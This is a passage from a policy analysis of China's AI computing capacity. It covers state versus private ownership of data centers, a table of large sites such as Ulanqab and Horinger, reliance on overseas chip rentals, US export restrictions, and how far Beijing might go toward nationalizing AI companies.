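The rule helps Chinese chipmakers but limits computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work. By Epoch AI's figures, a large site in Inner Mongolia that probably uses Huawei chips needs about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than twice as much as Colossus 2. In November 2025, China began subsidizing up to half of the electricity costs of data centers that use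 domestic chips. For now, the rule leaves state-funded centers with weaker hardware than private companies can rent abroad.

### Where the leading models come from

Developers rarely disclose where they train their models, but satellite images and company statements give some idea of who has the large sites. The first three rows of the table use estimates from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The last row is converted from China Mobile's 2024 figure, assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

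| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 | 221 |
| Huawei Horinger, Hohhot | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 |
| China Mobile, Hohhot (2024) | Presumably China Mobile | About 7,000 | Unknown |

Private companies seem to own the chips at the first three, though the link between ByteDance and the Ulanqab site is speculative. VNET, a data center company listed in the United States, runs that site and says it is used for training. The state has some involvement there, since VNET signed the campus deal with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, part of a state-owned group.

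The whole Ulanqab site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization. A run of that size is enough for a strong model, but Colossus 2 has twelve times Ulanqab's capacity. If China adopted the cutoff of 800,000 H100-equivalents used in earlier examples, the state would take none of these sites. Ulanqab would still be under half the cutoff after its planned expansion to 388,000 H100-equivalents in 2027.

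Chinese developers have done much of their frontier training outside China. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, calls rented overseas capacity a crucial workaround for developers who wanted to train the most advanced models but couldn't import the best chips. Most of the rented data centers are in Southeast Asia. Everlyn and colleagues expect the big Chinese companies' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of chips the companies rent from Western cloud providers.

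That forecast may already be out of date. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips. Z.ai, a leading developer, has fallen behind schedule on its next model, and its competitor Moonshot warned that the time between major releases could grow from six months to over a year. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, although they can't keep up with demand. The Chinese government could not have protected companies' remote access to Nvidia chips by owning data centers at home.

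Money is another limit. ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that China's AI construction is only 15 to 20 percent of the American level. Stan's *China’s AI financing gap* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". DeepSeek may use a state-owned building, since Data Center Map's directory entry *China Mobile Hohhot* lists it as a tenant, but the entry is weak evidence and doesn't show whether DeepSeek trains models there.

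There seems to be no reliable breakdown of China's AI chips by state and private ownership. Published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Epoch AI counts chips sold to Chinese companies, excluding smuggled ones, but warns that these sales don't mean the government owns the chips. A large private or military cluster could be missing from the table.

State ownership therefore seems widespread among mid-sized Chinese sites and less common at the frontier, but this is an inference from patchy data. The pattern also didn't result from a test of frontier ownership, since local governments built centers to attract business while the companies with the most demand built or rented their own. The idle centers are good evidence against building before anyone has agreed to use the machines, but much weaker evidence against Hammond's plan, which would have required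 the leading developers to use the state's sites for their largest runs.

### How far Beijing might go

China's government has influence over private AI companies that ownership figures don't capture. WireScreen (2026), which traces Chinese corporate ownership, found that 18 government bodies together hold 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company. None appears on its direct share register, because all invest through funds or partnerships. The largest holder, the national pension fund, has 7.4 percent. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that the central and local governments mostly work with companies in a "subtle and collaborative" way, contrary to the usual picture of top-down control.

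The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and says China is further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume. Beijing can already influence companies through licences, procurement, data rules and access to computing, and a takeover might drive away the researchers who make a company valuable. Beijing might go further if a company with an indispensable model refused its guidance, if AI caused a serious safety or political incident, or if a crisis over Taiwan broke out. An American breakthrough could also lead it to go further if it thought its own companies had the wrong incentives. Even then, the magazine expects tighter licensing and state allocation of computing power before any seizure.

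The magazine's last condition is a loss of control over computing, for example because leading developers depend on foreign clusters in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable. Many already do, but new American restrictions are pushing them back toward domestic suppliers. That would make it easier for Beijing to decide who gets the scarce chips.

The Chinese state could also come to own frontier-scale clusters by building them, without taking any from a private company. State-owned China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers and is developing gigawatt-scale campuses. To reach frontier scale, it would need far more good chips than Chinese manufacturers can now supply.
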